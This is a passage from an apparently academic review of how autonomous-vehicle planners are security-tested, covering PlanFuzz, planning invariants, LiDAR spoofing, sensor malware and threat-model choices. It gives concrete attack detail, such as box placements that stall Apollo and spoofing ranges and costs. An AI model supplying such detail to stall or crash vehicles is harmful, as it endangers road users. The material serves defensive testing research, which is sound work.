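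Some planners also wait too long after a pedestrian has gone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware in simulation, giving it the true positions of other road users, and rated its behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. In 71 per cent of the crosswalk tests, the car waited several seconds after the pedestrian had crossed. In 67 per cent of another set of tests, it stayed too far from a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane.

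Autoware still passed both sets of tests, because Liu and colleagues count only collisions as failures. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79 per cent of tests. Over whole simulated trips, it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Excess caution at one kind of crossing therefore does not show that a planner is too cautious overall. The planning invariants test only for needless caution, so they would miss these collisions.

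### A vehicle close behind

Another debatable case is the Apollo fault in which a vehicle following in the same lane prevents a lane change. A planner has good reason to be wary of a close follower, whose driver may be about to pull into the same gap and may not have time to react if the Apollo car slows down before moving over.

Apollo's code instead counts a nearby vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. That distance is too large. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a vehicle 2.11 metres wide in the middle of the car's current lane has its near side 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the centre of the target lane. Apollo therefore counts a vehicle directly behind the car as being in the target lane. In Wan and colleagues' simulation, the car stayed in its lane and missed its turn even though the target lane was empty ahead and behind.

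Knowing the reason helps decide what the developer should repair, but the invariant still has to justify calling the behaviour a fault. FollowVehicle applies only if the follower is at least g metres behind. Wan and colleagues write that the attack works at following distances of up to 8 metres. At 30 kilometres per hour, 8 metres is slightly less than a one-second gap, which many drivers would call tailgating. At 15 kilometres per hour, it is nearly two seconds. If the tester sets g to a two-second gap, even a follower 8 metres behind is too close at both speeds, though only just at the lower one, so the invariant no longer requires a lane change. If g is 5 metres, a follower between 5 and 8 metres behind meets the condition at either speed.

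The threat model raises a similar problem because it requires the attacker's objects to follow basic traffic law and driving norms, which a persistent tailgater may not do. The evidence for a planner fault is strongest in slow traffic approaching a junction, where close following is normal, and weakest on a fast road.

As with the pedestrian, the length of the delay matters. The car can reasonably wait a few seconds to see what the follower does, but if the target lane has been empty throughout, it is unreasonable to abandon every attempt to change lanes until the turn has passed.

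A third dispute concerns lane borrowing. When a stationary vehicle blocks the road, Apollo checks for another stationary object ahead of that vehicle. If there is one, Apollo treats both as a queue and waits. Wan and colleagues' invariant requires the car to pass whether the second object is a parked vehicle or a cardboard box. Waiting is a convincing fault in the case of the box, because vehicles don't queue behind boxes. But two stationary vehicles look like a queue, and a human driver might also wait for some time before pulling out. A tester could keep the rule for boxes and add a waiting period for vehicles.

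### Other rules for recognising a needless stop

Some testers avoid these judgements with a simple time limit. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 7.0 with one other vehicle on the road. It recorded a failure if the car hit something, stood still beyond a set time, or did not complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre. It found 520 failures in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes.

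The time limit catches faults that no planning invariant for objects would cover. In one, the car stopped slightly past the line at a stop sign, and a route change cleared Apollo's record that it was handling a stop sign. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine could remove this one, so the car waited indefinitely.

Under the same limit, some stops that are easier to defend also count as failures. In 30 of the failures, the car stood behind a stationary vehicle near a junction, where Apollo forbids lane changes. Kim and colleagues consider this a fault because, according to Apollo's documentation, the car should find another route after a long wait. But an attacker could block any car's lane with a vehicle, so the case would be a poor test of the objects-only threat model. Kim and colleagues also point out that a car behind a stationary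 vehicle could reasonably wait, change lane, or briefly move out of its lane and return.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses human driving as the standard for testing learned driving models. A car has stalled if it makes less than half the human driver's progress and comes to rest. A stop does not count if the human also stopped, the car is waiting shortly before a stop line, or another road user blocks the way. For one model, this rule agreed with manual inspection in 47 of 48 events.

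That is good agreement, but the rule would need care in an attack test because the human driver in the recording never saw the attacker's boxes. If a tester added a box to the middle of the lane afterwards, the car would be right to stop, but none of the excuses would apply, since the human had kept going and a box is not a road user. The tester would have to record people driving past the same objects, or also keep Wan and colleagues' limits on placement.

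Cheng and colleagues compare the car's path with one that a person has already confirmed as the best route. Their tool adds objects where they should not block this route, runs Apollo again, and checks how much of the new path overlaps the old one. It skips any run in which the car fails to finish the trip, so it finds needless detours but not permanent stops.

The tool flagged about 64 poor routes on average, but the researchers unanimously agreed with it on only about 39 of them. They accepted every case in lane following, where the best path is obvious, but fewer than half of those involving U-turns. This supports treating the blocked lane as a clearer fault than an abandoned manoeuvre at a busy junction.

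One of their checks would also be useful for planning invariants. After adding the objects, they drove the car along its original path to see whether it could still complete the trip, and it could in about 98 per cent of cases. A tester who suspects that a stop was justified can do the same and base the argument on the measured clearance. The replay shows only that the path was physically open, so it can't settle whether a pedestrian looked likely to step into it.

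### Security faults and safety problems

Wan and colleagues count a reliability problem as a security fault if an attacker can readily trigger it. This affects how a team ranks faults, because safety engineers normally consider how often a situation occurs. Two pieces of rubbish will rarely land on opposite sides of a narrow lane, each within about 10 centimetres of the line, so the Apollo fault might contribute almost nothing to a figure such as failures per million miles. But an attacker with two boxes can create the situation whenever it would do the most damage, however rare it is in normal traffic.

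Liu and colleagues' tests show how faults that look alike can rank differently. In a simulated roundabout, Autoware sometimes changed its path to avoid an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, and the developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it. An attacker would find that position hard to reproduce, so this was mainly a reliability problem.

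In another test, Autoware stopped during a left turn on green because it predicted that a vehicle on the crossing road would run a red light. A driver could cause that stop deliberately by approaching the red light at normal speed. An objects-only attacker could therefore use this fault, but the fault is in Autoware's prediction, which ignored the traffic lights. A planner test that supplies correct predictions would not reveal it.

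Other faults need no outside object. Kim and colleagues found that Apollo failed to plan a route across two neighbouring lanes because their centres were 3.88 metres apart on the map, above its limit of 3.8 metres. The developer should repair this fault, but it does not belong in a list of what an objects-only attacker can do, because such an attacker cannot change the distance between lanes on the map.

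A tester can separate many of these cases by running the same drive with and without the added objects. If the car fails both times, the objects did not cause the failure. If it fails only with the objects present, the tester still has to check that they met the invariant's conditions and that a person could put them there again.

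## Deciding whether the attacker can also corrupt the sensors

An attacker who controls only outside objects has to put a real box in the street to get a box into the planner's input. An attacker who can also corrupt the sensors can make the car report a box on an empty road or hide a real one. Wan and colleagues describe this stronger attacker but do not test it. Anyone writing a threat model has to decide whether to include it, because the choice changes which failures count and who has to fix them.

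The term "sensor-compromising" covers attackers with very different means. One sends false signals to the sensors from outside the car, another alters messages between the car's software components, and another plants malware in a sensor before the attack. The table compares all of them with the objects-only attacker.

| | Objects only | False signals | Altered messages | Sensor malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
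| Planner inputs it can produce | Correct reports of real objects | False or missing objects and a wrong car position, within physical limits | Anything that the altered channel carries | False or missing objects from one sensor, or no data at all |
| Access | The street | The street, within range of the sensor | The car's internal network or computer | The sensor's software, once, before the attack |
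| Equipment | Boxes, bicycles, a vehicle | Spoofing equipment | Malicious code | Malicious code and a way to trigger it |
| Visibility | In plain view, but ordinary | Signal usually invisible, device nearby | Nothing in the street | At most a person with a trigger |
| Goals | Needless stops, abandoned manoeuvres | The same, and collisions with hidden obstacles | The same, and collisions with hidden obstacles | The same, and collisions with hidden obstacles |
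| Component at fault | Planner | Sensor or perception, sometimes also the planner | Message security, sometimes also the planner | Sensor, sometimes also the planner |

The main difference in goals is that an attacker who corrupts the sensors can try to hide an obstacle, while a person with a cardboard box can only add to what the car sees. Even a well-designed planner will not brake for a stationary vehicle ahead if that vehicle is missing from its input.

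### False signals from outside the car

Before 2025, researchers had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing only at short range and low speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier experiments, none with a range over 15 metres or a target approaching faster than 5 kilometres per hour. The paper's own roadside equipment can track the LiDAR on a car approaching at 60 kilometres per hour, starting from 110 metres away.

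In their main experiment, a pedestrian stood beside a private test road while the attack tried to remove them from the LiDAR data. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is the braking distance at this speed, without any allowance for reaction time. The car covers more than 8 metres in half a second, so it would probably have hit a pedestrian in its lane if it first noticed them at 20 metres.

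Some newer LiDARs mark their laser pulses to recognise their own echoes. Sato and colleagues developed a variant of the attack for these sensors. At 60 kilometres per hour, it always succeeded beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even that may overstate its effect, because the software detected the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at that range without any attack.

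Adding a false object is harder than hiding a real one. Sato and colleagues used a method that needs a LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern, and many newer models vary their timing. With an older model on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, they created a false wall of about 1,000 points at a distance of 20 to 30 metres. Within 10 metres, the wall had only about 400 points.

A person was driving in all these high-speed tests, so they show what the car would have detected, not how it would have reacted. Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, but at much lower speeds. At 5 kilometres per hour, it ran into an inflatable mock car, although it had stopped 7 metres short without the attack. At 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there during the attack. Sato and colleagues think the same results are very likely at higher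 speeds, and their detection figures support this, but their test site was too small to check.

The equipment cost about $2,300, plus $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. It works only on a flat, straight road, and the attacker must know the height of the car's LiDAR. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) examines how electromagnetic interference, rather than laser light, can disturb the circuits inside a LiDAR.

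For the other sensors, *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives mainly qualitative limits on attacks, drawn from 121 papers. False radar signals can add, hide or move objects, but they weaken with distance, and hiding an object takes a strong signal. Lasers and infrared light can disturb a camera's view of objects or traffic lights, but they are hard to aim and have less effect on nearby objects, which fill more of the image. An attacker using false satellite signals can often control the car's estimated position only to within a metre or so, and most cars also check their position against other sensors.

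Errors in the car's estimate of its own position can affect the planner even when the car detects every object correctly. Suppose a box stands 10 centimetres outside the right-hand edge of a lane. If the car thinks it is 20 centimetres further left than it really is, it also places the box 20 centimetres too far left on the map, which is 10 centimetres inside the lane. An attacker could therefore put a real box beside the lane and use a small position error to make it appear inside.

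LiDAR spoofing can also cause position errors. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes a roadside attacker who can identify the vehicle's LiDAR from its appearance or from documents. The attacker must also know the vehicle's fixed route, which is a reasonable assumption for an autonomous bus. The paper further assumes that the vehicle locates itself by LiDAR alone, which excludes any vehicle that also uses satellite positioning or motion sensors.

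Mirrors fall between the two threat models. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a flat mirror outside the car can redirect LiDAR beams so that false objects appear or real ones vanish. In simulation, this caused Autoware to drive hazardously. A mirror needs no electronics and anyone can carry one, so a threat model that allows any "object outside the car" would include it. But it works by making the LiDAR produce false readings. To keep the objects-only model distinct, the tester can limit it to attacks in which the car correctly identifies and locates each object. Mirrors would then count as spoofing attacks.

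### Altered messages inside the car

An attacker who can change messages between perception and planning doesn't have to deal with distance, weather or the car's speed. They can insert an object of any size at any position, delete a real one, or change a pedestrian's direction. They can also do damage without inventing anything, by interrupting the messages to or from a component so that its output arrives late or not at all. Shen and colleagues give this as an example of an attack on availability.

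Late data can be as harmful as false data. Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in recorded drives by one second, and software that combines LiDAR with camera images then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They were simulating an attack that slows LiDAR processing, but an attacker who could hold back messages would cause the same mismatch between LiDAR and camera data.

The main obstacle to corrupting sensor data is getting access to the network that carries it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) points out that an attacker needs this access to inject messages, and that the attack fails if the network authenticates and encrypts its traffic. The attacker may also need to regain access for each attack. A success rate at a given speed, such as "96 per cent at 60 kilometres per hour", is not useful here, because an attacker can nearly always change the data on a channel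 they control and cannot change it otherwise. A threat model should therefore name the channels that the attacker can alter and explain how they got access.

PlanFuzz writes objects directly into the planner's input, so in practice it can do much the same things as an attacker who can also corrupt the sensors. It represents an attacker limited to outside objects only because Wan and colleagues restrict what it may write.

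### Malware inside a sensor

Hallyburton and Pajic placed malware in a LiDAR's software, where it stayed inactive until it received a particular light signal. The malware could then add false people, remove real obstacles or shut off the sensor's output. The person sending the signal doesn't need access to the car at that point or knowledge of its position or route.

The researchers triggered the malware outdoors from about 90 metres away, and also on a vehicle passing at about 56 kilometres per hour. Indoors, the signal still worked after reflecting off walls and ceilings. They report that every trial eventually succeeded, but they describe only some of the conditions and give no success rate per attempt. In one recording, detection software detected a person who was not there in 77 per cent of 8,006 frames.

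They also tested the malware on a military-style ground vehicle running its normal driving software. When the LiDAR stopped sending data, the vehicle made an emergency stop. False people in its path made it swerve and eventually abandon its mission. When the malware hid a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into it. Each effect was demonstrated only once, so the tests show that these effects are possible but not how often they would occur.

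The biggest limitation is that engineers at the manufacturer, Ouster, helped install the malware on the sensor in a closed test environment. Hallyburton and Pajic did not find a weakness in Ouster's normal supply chain. They argue that a supplier, a software update or a maintenance visit could provide a way in, which is plausible but untested. The malware also activated by accident in some outdoor trials, which would make it harder to keep secret.

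The emergency stop matters for anyone testing for needless stops. A vehicle that loses its LiDAR should stop, so the planner behaved correctly, but the attacker still ended the trip. Safety measures that turn a possible collision into a stop can give this attacker what they want. Hallyburton and Pajic add that, from the vehicle's side, the event looked the same as an ordinary sensor fault, so an operator might replace the sensor without suspecting an attack.

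### Sensor fusion as a partial defence

Most self-driving cars combine data from several sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the pedestrian may still appear in the camera image. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects, from late fusion, which detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the results.

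With late fusion, the protection depends on how the car handles disagreement between sensors. If it accepts any object that one sensor reports, an attacker must fool every sensor that can see an obstacle to hide it, but only one sensor to create a false object. Requiring two sensors to agree makes false objects harder to create but real ones easier to hide. A developer worried about collisions would probably prefer the first rule, even though it makes needless stops easier to cause. Real systems can weigh the evidence more finely, but they still face this trade-off.

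There is little evidence on how well fusion works against attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with fusion. Success against a single sensor may therefore overstate the danger to a complete car. The Autoware test by Sato and colleagues doesn't show how well fusion works, because they describe only LiDAR-based detection in it.

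Hallyburton and Pajic's vehicle combined LiDAR with cameras and still hit the barrel. They did not examine its fusion software, but they suspect that it relies mainly on LiDAR to locate nearby obstacles. A different vehicle might give the camera more weight. Khan and colleagues simulated a combined attack on the camera and the LiDAR, and the fused system reported false objects with high confidence. This shows a weakness in the fusion method, but because the attack ran only in software, it does not show that somebody could coordinate both signals on a road.

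Sensor fusion offers no protection against an attacker who controls only outside objects. When a real box stands beside the lane, the camera and the LiDAR both detect it correctly. Better fusion could therefore defeat most false signals without fixing any of the faults that PlanFuzz found.

### Whether the stronger model contains the weaker one

Only some attackers who can corrupt the sensors can use false objects to reproduce everything that real ones can do. Testing against a sensor-corrupting attacker therefore does not always cover an attacker who controls only outside objects.

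An attacker who can write the planner's whole input can produce every input that real objects can produce when perception works properly, and many more. This stronger threat model therefore contains the weaker one, in which the attacker controls only outside objects.

However, the attacker needs to control the whole input. In Autoware, an attacker who controls only the object list can add a box but not the matching obstacle points, which the planner uses for emergency stops. They can also delete a real box, but its points remain and might still make the car brake.

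Now let S be the inputs that an attacker can produce with false signals. Some of S lies outside R, such as a missing pedestrian or a wall that appears in an instant. But parts of R may also lie outside S:

- Zhang and colleagues describe false LiDAR objects closer than 5 metres as difficult to create on modern sensors, whereas anyone can put a box 3 metres from a stationary car.
- The blocked-lane fault in Apollo needs two separate objects with a clear lane between them. Sato and colleagues created one wide wall.
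- The stop-sign fault in Apollo works with parked bicycles because the software recognises them as bicycles. A false shape in the LiDAR data, with nothing in the camera image, might not get the same label.
- A box can stay at the kerb all night without anyone attending to it, but a false object lasts only as long as the signal reaches the sensor.

The attacker's precision also matters, because an attacker who can control positions only to the nearest metre would need luck to hit the 10-centimetre margin of the Apollo fault. Autoware's fault has a wider margin, so it is a more realistic target for spoofing.

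The 5-metre limit may not protect the planner much. In Wan and colleagues' simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before the boxes, so false boxes would not have needed to appear any closer than that.

If the stronger attacker is defined as someone who can both corrupt the sensors and place real objects, that attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Wan and colleagues' wording suggests this definition, since they describe an attacker who "might also be able to compromise" the sensors. The tester would still have to run both kinds of test, because spoofing tests alone would not cover real objects such as the boxes.

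Even when the stronger threat model includes every input the weaker one allows, testing under the stronger model may miss faults that the weaker attacker could trigger, because PlanFuzz tries only a limited number of inputs. If a team lets it write any object list, it will test many objects inside the lane, where the planner should stop anyway, and fewer in the narrow strips beside the lane where the Apollo fault occurs. Only a proof that covered every possible input would automatically cover the real objects too.

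### Who is at fault when the data is false

Planning invariants still work when an attacker has corrupted the sensors, as long as the tester applies them to the planner's input. Let W be the objects actually around the car and O the objects in the planner's input. If the attacker controls only outside objects and perception works, W and O are the same apart from small measurement errors, but an attacker who also corrupts the sensors can make them differ completely.

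| Real scene (W) | Planner's input (O) | What the car does | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes outside the lane | The same boxes | Stops for good | Planner |
| Empty road | Box in the lane | Stops | Sensor or perception |
| Empty road | Boxes outside the lane | Stops for good | Planner, as well as sensor or perception |
| Box in the lane | Empty road | Hits the box | Sensor or perception |
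| Box outside the lane | Box in the lane, because the car's position is wrong | Stops | Localization |

If a false box appears inside the lane, the planner is right to stop, given the information it has. The invariant's conditions do not hold, so the test records no planner fault. If false boxes appear outside the lane, the conditions do hold, and a planner that stops permanently has broken the invariant just as it would with real boxes. Perception has also made an error, but fixing that error alone would still let an attacker trigger the planner's fault with two real cardboard boxes.

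The same rule in symbols, where Safe(O) means that every object in O meets the invariant's conditions, is:

Safe(O) ∧ Stop → planner fault

The formula does not include W. The tester needs W only to find out whether another component also failed, so a useful test record includes both the real scene and the planner's input.

The invariant does not account for hidden obstacles. If the malware removes a barrel from the data, the road in O is clear and the invariant requires the car to keep driving, so the planner passes the test even though the car crashes.

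This method of assigning fault assumes that the planner should believe its input, which is debatable. If an object's record gives it a very low probability of existing and the planner still makes an emergency stop, the planner's developers might share the blame. Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check whether their sensors are working properly and suggest that cars slow down when uncertain. A team that expects the planner to do this should add it as a separate requirement, with a stated probability or warning signal, because the original invariants do not cover it.

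Published descriptions can also make it unclear which component is at fault. Zhang and colleagues' overview of attacks correctly shows PlanFuzz leading from a physical object directly to a planning error, but in their discussion they describe planning attacks as starting with errors in perception or localization. A developer who read only that discussion might try to repair the object detector, although in PlanFuzz's tests the planner received correct information about every object.

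### Testing the planner with false detections

Wan and colleagues chose the weaker model because its attacks are cheaper and more realistic. The cost argument has weakened since 2022, because Sato and colleagues have attacked a LiDAR at city speeds with equipment a determined group could afford. Spoofing is still more expensive than leaving out two cardboard boxes, which costs almost nothing and requires no skill. A spoofing attacker also has to stay near the road with a device that would be hard to explain, whereas the boxes can be left unattended.

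A stronger reply to Wan and colleagues is that a planner can handle every real object well and still fail on false ones. Real objects move smoothly, keep their size and don't suddenly become something else. Developers can easily rely on this without noticing.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows how this could happen. They repeatedly switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software dropped the original car and started a new record for the supposed motorcycle, without the earlier movement history. A planner might be written to move off once a pedestrian beside a crosswalk has stood still for five seconds. If a similar attack kept creating new records for the pedestrian, the five-second count might restart each time, and the autonomous car might never leave. A real pedestrian could not easily cause this hypothetical fault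 just by standing there.

A planner might also fail after the false object has gone. If a box appears in the lane for one second and then disappears, the car should brake and then continue. A planner that had stored the box in its internal variables might stay stopped, much as Apollo waited at an imaginary wall in Kim and colleagues' tests. To create the same test with a real box, somebody would have to carry it away.

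A team can look for both kinds of fault with PlanFuzz's method, without buying spoofing equipment. It would keep the invariants' conditions on position but relax the rules that make objects behave realistically. Boxes could appear and disappear, change size or flicker between labels, as long as they stayed outside the lane. To test recovery, the team could briefly put a box in the lane and apply the invariant only after removing it. Zhang and colleagues list stopping a car with false objects beside the road as a possible attack that researchers have hardly explored. Their own experiments covered other attacks.

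Tests that feed the planner false data show how it responds, but not whether an attacker could produce that data. A useful report would mark each fault as one that real objects can cause, one that resembles data produced by a published spoofing attack, or one that requires control of the messages sent to the planner. Faults that real objects can cause should normally come first, because the others take more work for an attacker to produce.

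### Choosing a model

For a team that develops only the planner, the objects-only model is the better starting point. It excludes most failures that the team cannot repair, and people can check its results with a box and a tape measure. Once the testing tool exists, adding false detections outside the lane takes little extra work. The team should report the results from false detections separately, so that readers don't mistake a flickering detection for something a passer-by could create.

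A team responsible for the whole car can't leave out an attacker who can corrupt the sensors, because only that attacker can hide an obstacle. The team's tests also have to include the sensors and the fusion software. Almost any planner will cause a collision if a test deletes a pedestrian from its input, so such a test doesn't measure how hard the pedestrian would be to hide.

The choice of stronger attacker should depend on the vehicle. False LiDAR signals matter more if the car has an older LiDAR with a predictable scan, relies heavily on that one sensor, or follows a fixed route where somebody could set up equipment in advance. Altered messages matter more if the internal network does not authenticate its traffic, and sensor malware if the operator cannot check what software its sensors run. For example, there is good reason to include a roadside spoofer from the start in the threat model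 for an autonomous bus that steers mainly by an old LiDAR and passes the same flat, straight stretch of road every twenty minutes.

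## Searching the planner's code for faults

Even a strict threat model permits far more tests than anyone could run, and only a few of the permitted positions for two boxes trigger the blocked-lane fault in Apollo. A tool that places objects at random therefore wastes most of its tests. To find faults in fewer tests, it needs a measure of how close each unsuccessful test came to triggering one.

### Why the planner's decision is a poor guide

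PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tests other software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many fuzzers change an input slightly, keep the change if it brings the software closer to failing, and repeat. For collisions, a fuzzer can measure closeness from outside the car, since passing another vehicle with 20 centimetres to spare is closer to a crash than passing it with 2 metres.

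A needless stop gives no such warning. Suppose a fuzzer starts with two boxes a metre from the Apollo lane, one on each side, and moves them closer. The planner decides to drive when the boxes are 30 centimetres from the lines and still does at 11, but at 10 it decides to stop. A fuzzer that uses only these decisions would rate 11 centimetres no better than a metre.

Wan and colleagues illustrated the problem by fixing one box beside the left lane line, 15 metres ahead of the car, and scoring different positions of a second box in two ways. Earlier tools used a robustness score, which measures from outside the code how far a run is from breaking a stated rule. In this test, that score changed only when the planner's decision changed. The team's own score uses values from inside the code, and it fell as the second box approached the positions that trigger the fault.

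Apollo's code compares the free width of the lane with the car's width of 2.11 metres. With the boxes 11 centimetres out, the free width is 2.12 metres, one centimetre above the threshold. PlanFuzz records comparisons like this while the planner runs and combines them into one number, the vulnerability distance. A smaller distance means the run came closer to a decision that breaks a planning invariant.

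### Preparing the planner

The tester supplies the planner's source code, recorded planner inputs with the map, and the invariants for the driving situations of interest. The tester also marks the lines of code that indicate a failure. In the lane example, this is the line that declares the lane blocked. In other cases, it may be a call to the function that builds a stop decision. One of the researchers, who knew the planning code well, marked fewer than 50 lines in total, in less than an hour.

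PlanFuzz then analyses the code once, before any tests. It builds a program dependence graph, which links each statement to the condition that decides whether it runs (a control link) and to the earlier statements that calculated the values it uses (data links). The tool follows these links back from the marked lines and collects every condition that can affect whether the planner reaches them.

In the lane code, two conditions matter:

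- The width check compares the free width with the car's width. Control links alone connect it to the marked line, so Wan and colleagues call it critical.
- The side check decides whether an obstacle stands left or right of the lane's centre. This determines which lane boundary the code moves, so it affects the marked line only through a data link, and Wan and colleagues call it non-critical.

The tool also adds code to each condition, a step called instrumentation. In every later run, this code logs the two values the condition compared and the branch the planner took.

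### One round of the search

PlanFuzz uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by altering them, mixing them and keeping the best. Each candidate is a set of added objects, and each object plays the part of a gene. The search starts from a seed, the planner's recorded input at a single decision. A round then goes as follows:

1. The tool changes some objects at random and swaps others between candidates.
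2. It moves any object that breaks the invariant's conditions to a permitted position.
3. It gives vehicles and pedestrians speeds and paths that also meet the conditions.
4. It restores the planner's saved internal variables and runs the planner on each candidate.
5. If the planner reaches a marked line, the tool reports a fault.
6. Otherwise, it scores the candidates and keeps those with the smallest vulnerability distance.

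The search from a seed ends when it finds a fault or when the best score has not changed for 100 rounds. Wan and colleagues ran the search several times from each seed to increase the chance of finding different faults.

For the first random placements, PlanFuzz moves a misplaced box to the nearest permitted point. In later rounds, when a change pushes a box sideways into the lane, the tool moves it further in the same direction, by the width of the road plus the width of the box. If it used the nearest permitted point here too, a box that started on the right of the road would keep returning to the right.

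For example, a box 0.5 metres wide stands 10 centimetres outside the right-hand edge of the 2.7-metre lane. A random change moves it half a metre to the left, so it reaches 40 centimetres into the lane. The tool then moves it another 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2 metres to the left, without changing its position along the road, which puts it 40 centimetres outside the left-hand edge. Wan and colleagues refer to the car's width in explaining this step, but their formula uses the object's width.

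These jumps across the lane help the search when it is stuck with both boxes on the same side. The code uses only the box that reaches furthest towards the lane on each side, so the other box has no effect, and small movements of either box cannot cause the fault.

### The formulas

The vulnerability distance combines two measurements for each condition. The first, control-flow distance, is the number of control links between the condition and the nearest marked line. Let p be a condition, T the set of marked lines, and Dep(p, t) the chain of links from p to a line t:

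CFD(p, T) = the minimum, over all t in T, of Σ CFD(e) for the control links e in Dep(p, t)

In the lane example, each control link adds 1 to the distance and the data link adds 0. The width check is one control link from the marked line, so its distance is 1. The side check is connected to the line by two control links and a data link, so its distance is 2.

The second measurement, data-flow distance, shows how close the condition came to going the other way. For a critical condition:

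DFD(p) = 1 if the planner never reached p
DFD(p) = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × m / M otherwise

In this run, the planner took the branch leading towards the marked line n₁ times and the other branch n₂ times. The smallest difference between the two compared values in this run is m, and the largest in the search so far is M.

For a non-critical condition, the tool cannot know which branch is better. It therefore measures the difference on both branches and weights each by how often the planner took it:

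DFD(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) × m₁ / M₁ + n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × m₂ / M₂

The vulnerability distance is a weighted sum over all the conditions:

D(T) = Σ CFD(p, T) × DFD(p) for critical conditions + c × Σ CFD(p, T) × DFD(p) for non-critical conditions

The constant c gives the non-critical conditions less weight, because the tool has less precise information about them.

### The score for the blocked lane

Before any boxes are near the lane, both data-flow distances are 1. The score is therefore (1 × 1) + c × (2 × 1) = 1 + 2c.

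If a box sits 0.3 metres outside each edge of the 2.7-metre lane, the formula in the section on invariants gives a free width of 2.5 metres, which is 0.39 metres above the threshold. Without boxes, the free width exceeds the threshold by 2.7 − 2.11 = 0.59 metres. The boxes therefore lower the width check's part of the score from 1 to 0.39 / 0.59, or about 0.66. The table repeats this calculation for other box positions. These illustrative figures come from the formulas, with M taken as 0.59 metres, and not from a run of PlanFuzz.

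| Distance of each box from its line | Free width | Gap to threshold | Width check's part of the score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.70 m | 0.59 m | 1.00 | Drive |
| 0.30 m | 2.50 m | 0.39 m | 0.66 | Drive |
| 0.20 m | 2.30 m | 0.19 m | 0.32 | Drive |
| 0.11 m | 2.12 m | 0.01 m | 0.02 | Drive |
| 0.10 m | 2.10 m | None | 0 | Stop |

While the boxes are more than 0.4 metres from the lines, Apollo's buffer does not reach the lane, so the side check guides the search instead of the width check. The side check compares the position of a box's centre with the centre of the lane, so its part of the score falls as the box approaches from any distance. If the boxes in the example are half a metre wide, their centres are 1.9 metres from the lane's centre. If the furthest boxes so far were 19 metres away on each side, the side check's data-flow distance is 0.1, and the whole score is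 about 0.66 + 0.2c.

The score also rewards partial solutions. A single box touching its line never stops the car, but it narrows the free width to 2.3 metres and lowers the width check's part of the score to 0.32, so the search will tend to keep that candidate. It can then swap in a box from another candidate that has one in the right place on the opposite side.

The line numbers for the example in the original do not match. The side check is on line 8 in the printed code but line 7 in part of the appendix, and another passage in the appendix lists the two checks on lines 17 and 22.

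### What the code guidance contributes

Wan and colleagues tested how much each part of PlanFuzz contributed by removing it. They ran the full tool and three alternatives ten times each, for 24 hours per run, using the seeds from which PlanFuzz had found its nine faults. One alternative placed objects at random within the rules, without the score. Another kept the score but did not move objects back within the rules. The third was Protobuf-mutator, a general-purpose fuzzer for the message format that both planners use.

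| Version | Mean time to find a fault | Apollo's blocked lane | Mean for the other eight faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PlanFuzz | 46 s | 165 s | 32 s |
| Without code guidance | 208 s | 1,278 s | 74 s |
| Without rule-aware placement | 165 s | 276 s | 151 s |
| General-purpose fuzzer | Found none | Not found | Found none |

Rule-aware placement, which puts objects only where they may legitimately stand, usually saved more search time than code guidance. For eight of the nine faults, removing rule-aware placement slowed the search by a factor of nearly 5, while removing code guidance slowed it by a factor of about 2.3. Code guidance has the larger effect on the overall means, but the ninth fault, the blocked lane, accounts for most of that difference.

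The blocked-lane fault is unusual in needing two boxes, both close to the lane lines. Random placement took 193 seconds on average to find Autoware's version, which has a wider buffer, while the full tool took 53. For the fault in which a following vehicle prevents a lane change, random placement took 21 seconds and the full tool 19, a difference that is not statistically significant. Guidance therefore helps most when a fault requires several objects in narrow positions, and these are also the faults an outsider is least likely to find by experimenting.

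The general-purpose fuzzer lacked both the score and the placement rules, so its failure is harder to interpret. Each of the other two alternatives lacked only one and still found all nine faults. Wan and colleagues report that PlanFuzz was at least 57 times faster than this fuzzer, but their times imply a much larger factor, since 24 hours is over 500 times the 165 seconds PlanFuzz needed for its slowest fault.

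The comparison does not measure how much having the code helps, because even the version without guidance used the marked lines to recognise a fault and restored the planner's internal variables before each test. A tester without the code would have to judge from outside whether each stop was a fault, and could not start from an exact internal state.

PlanFuzz has many seeds to search, so saving two or three minutes on each could add up. Wan and colleagues count 28,789 seeds in their evaluation, 9,676 for Apollo and 19,113 for Autoware. If guidance saved the average 162 seconds on every seed, it would save about 54 days of computing on a single machine. The real saving could be quite different, since most seeds may not lead to a fault. The paper's introduction gives only 11,912 seeds. The larger figure is more likely to be right, because the paper's decision counts for each drive add up to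 28,880.

### Why the search misses faults

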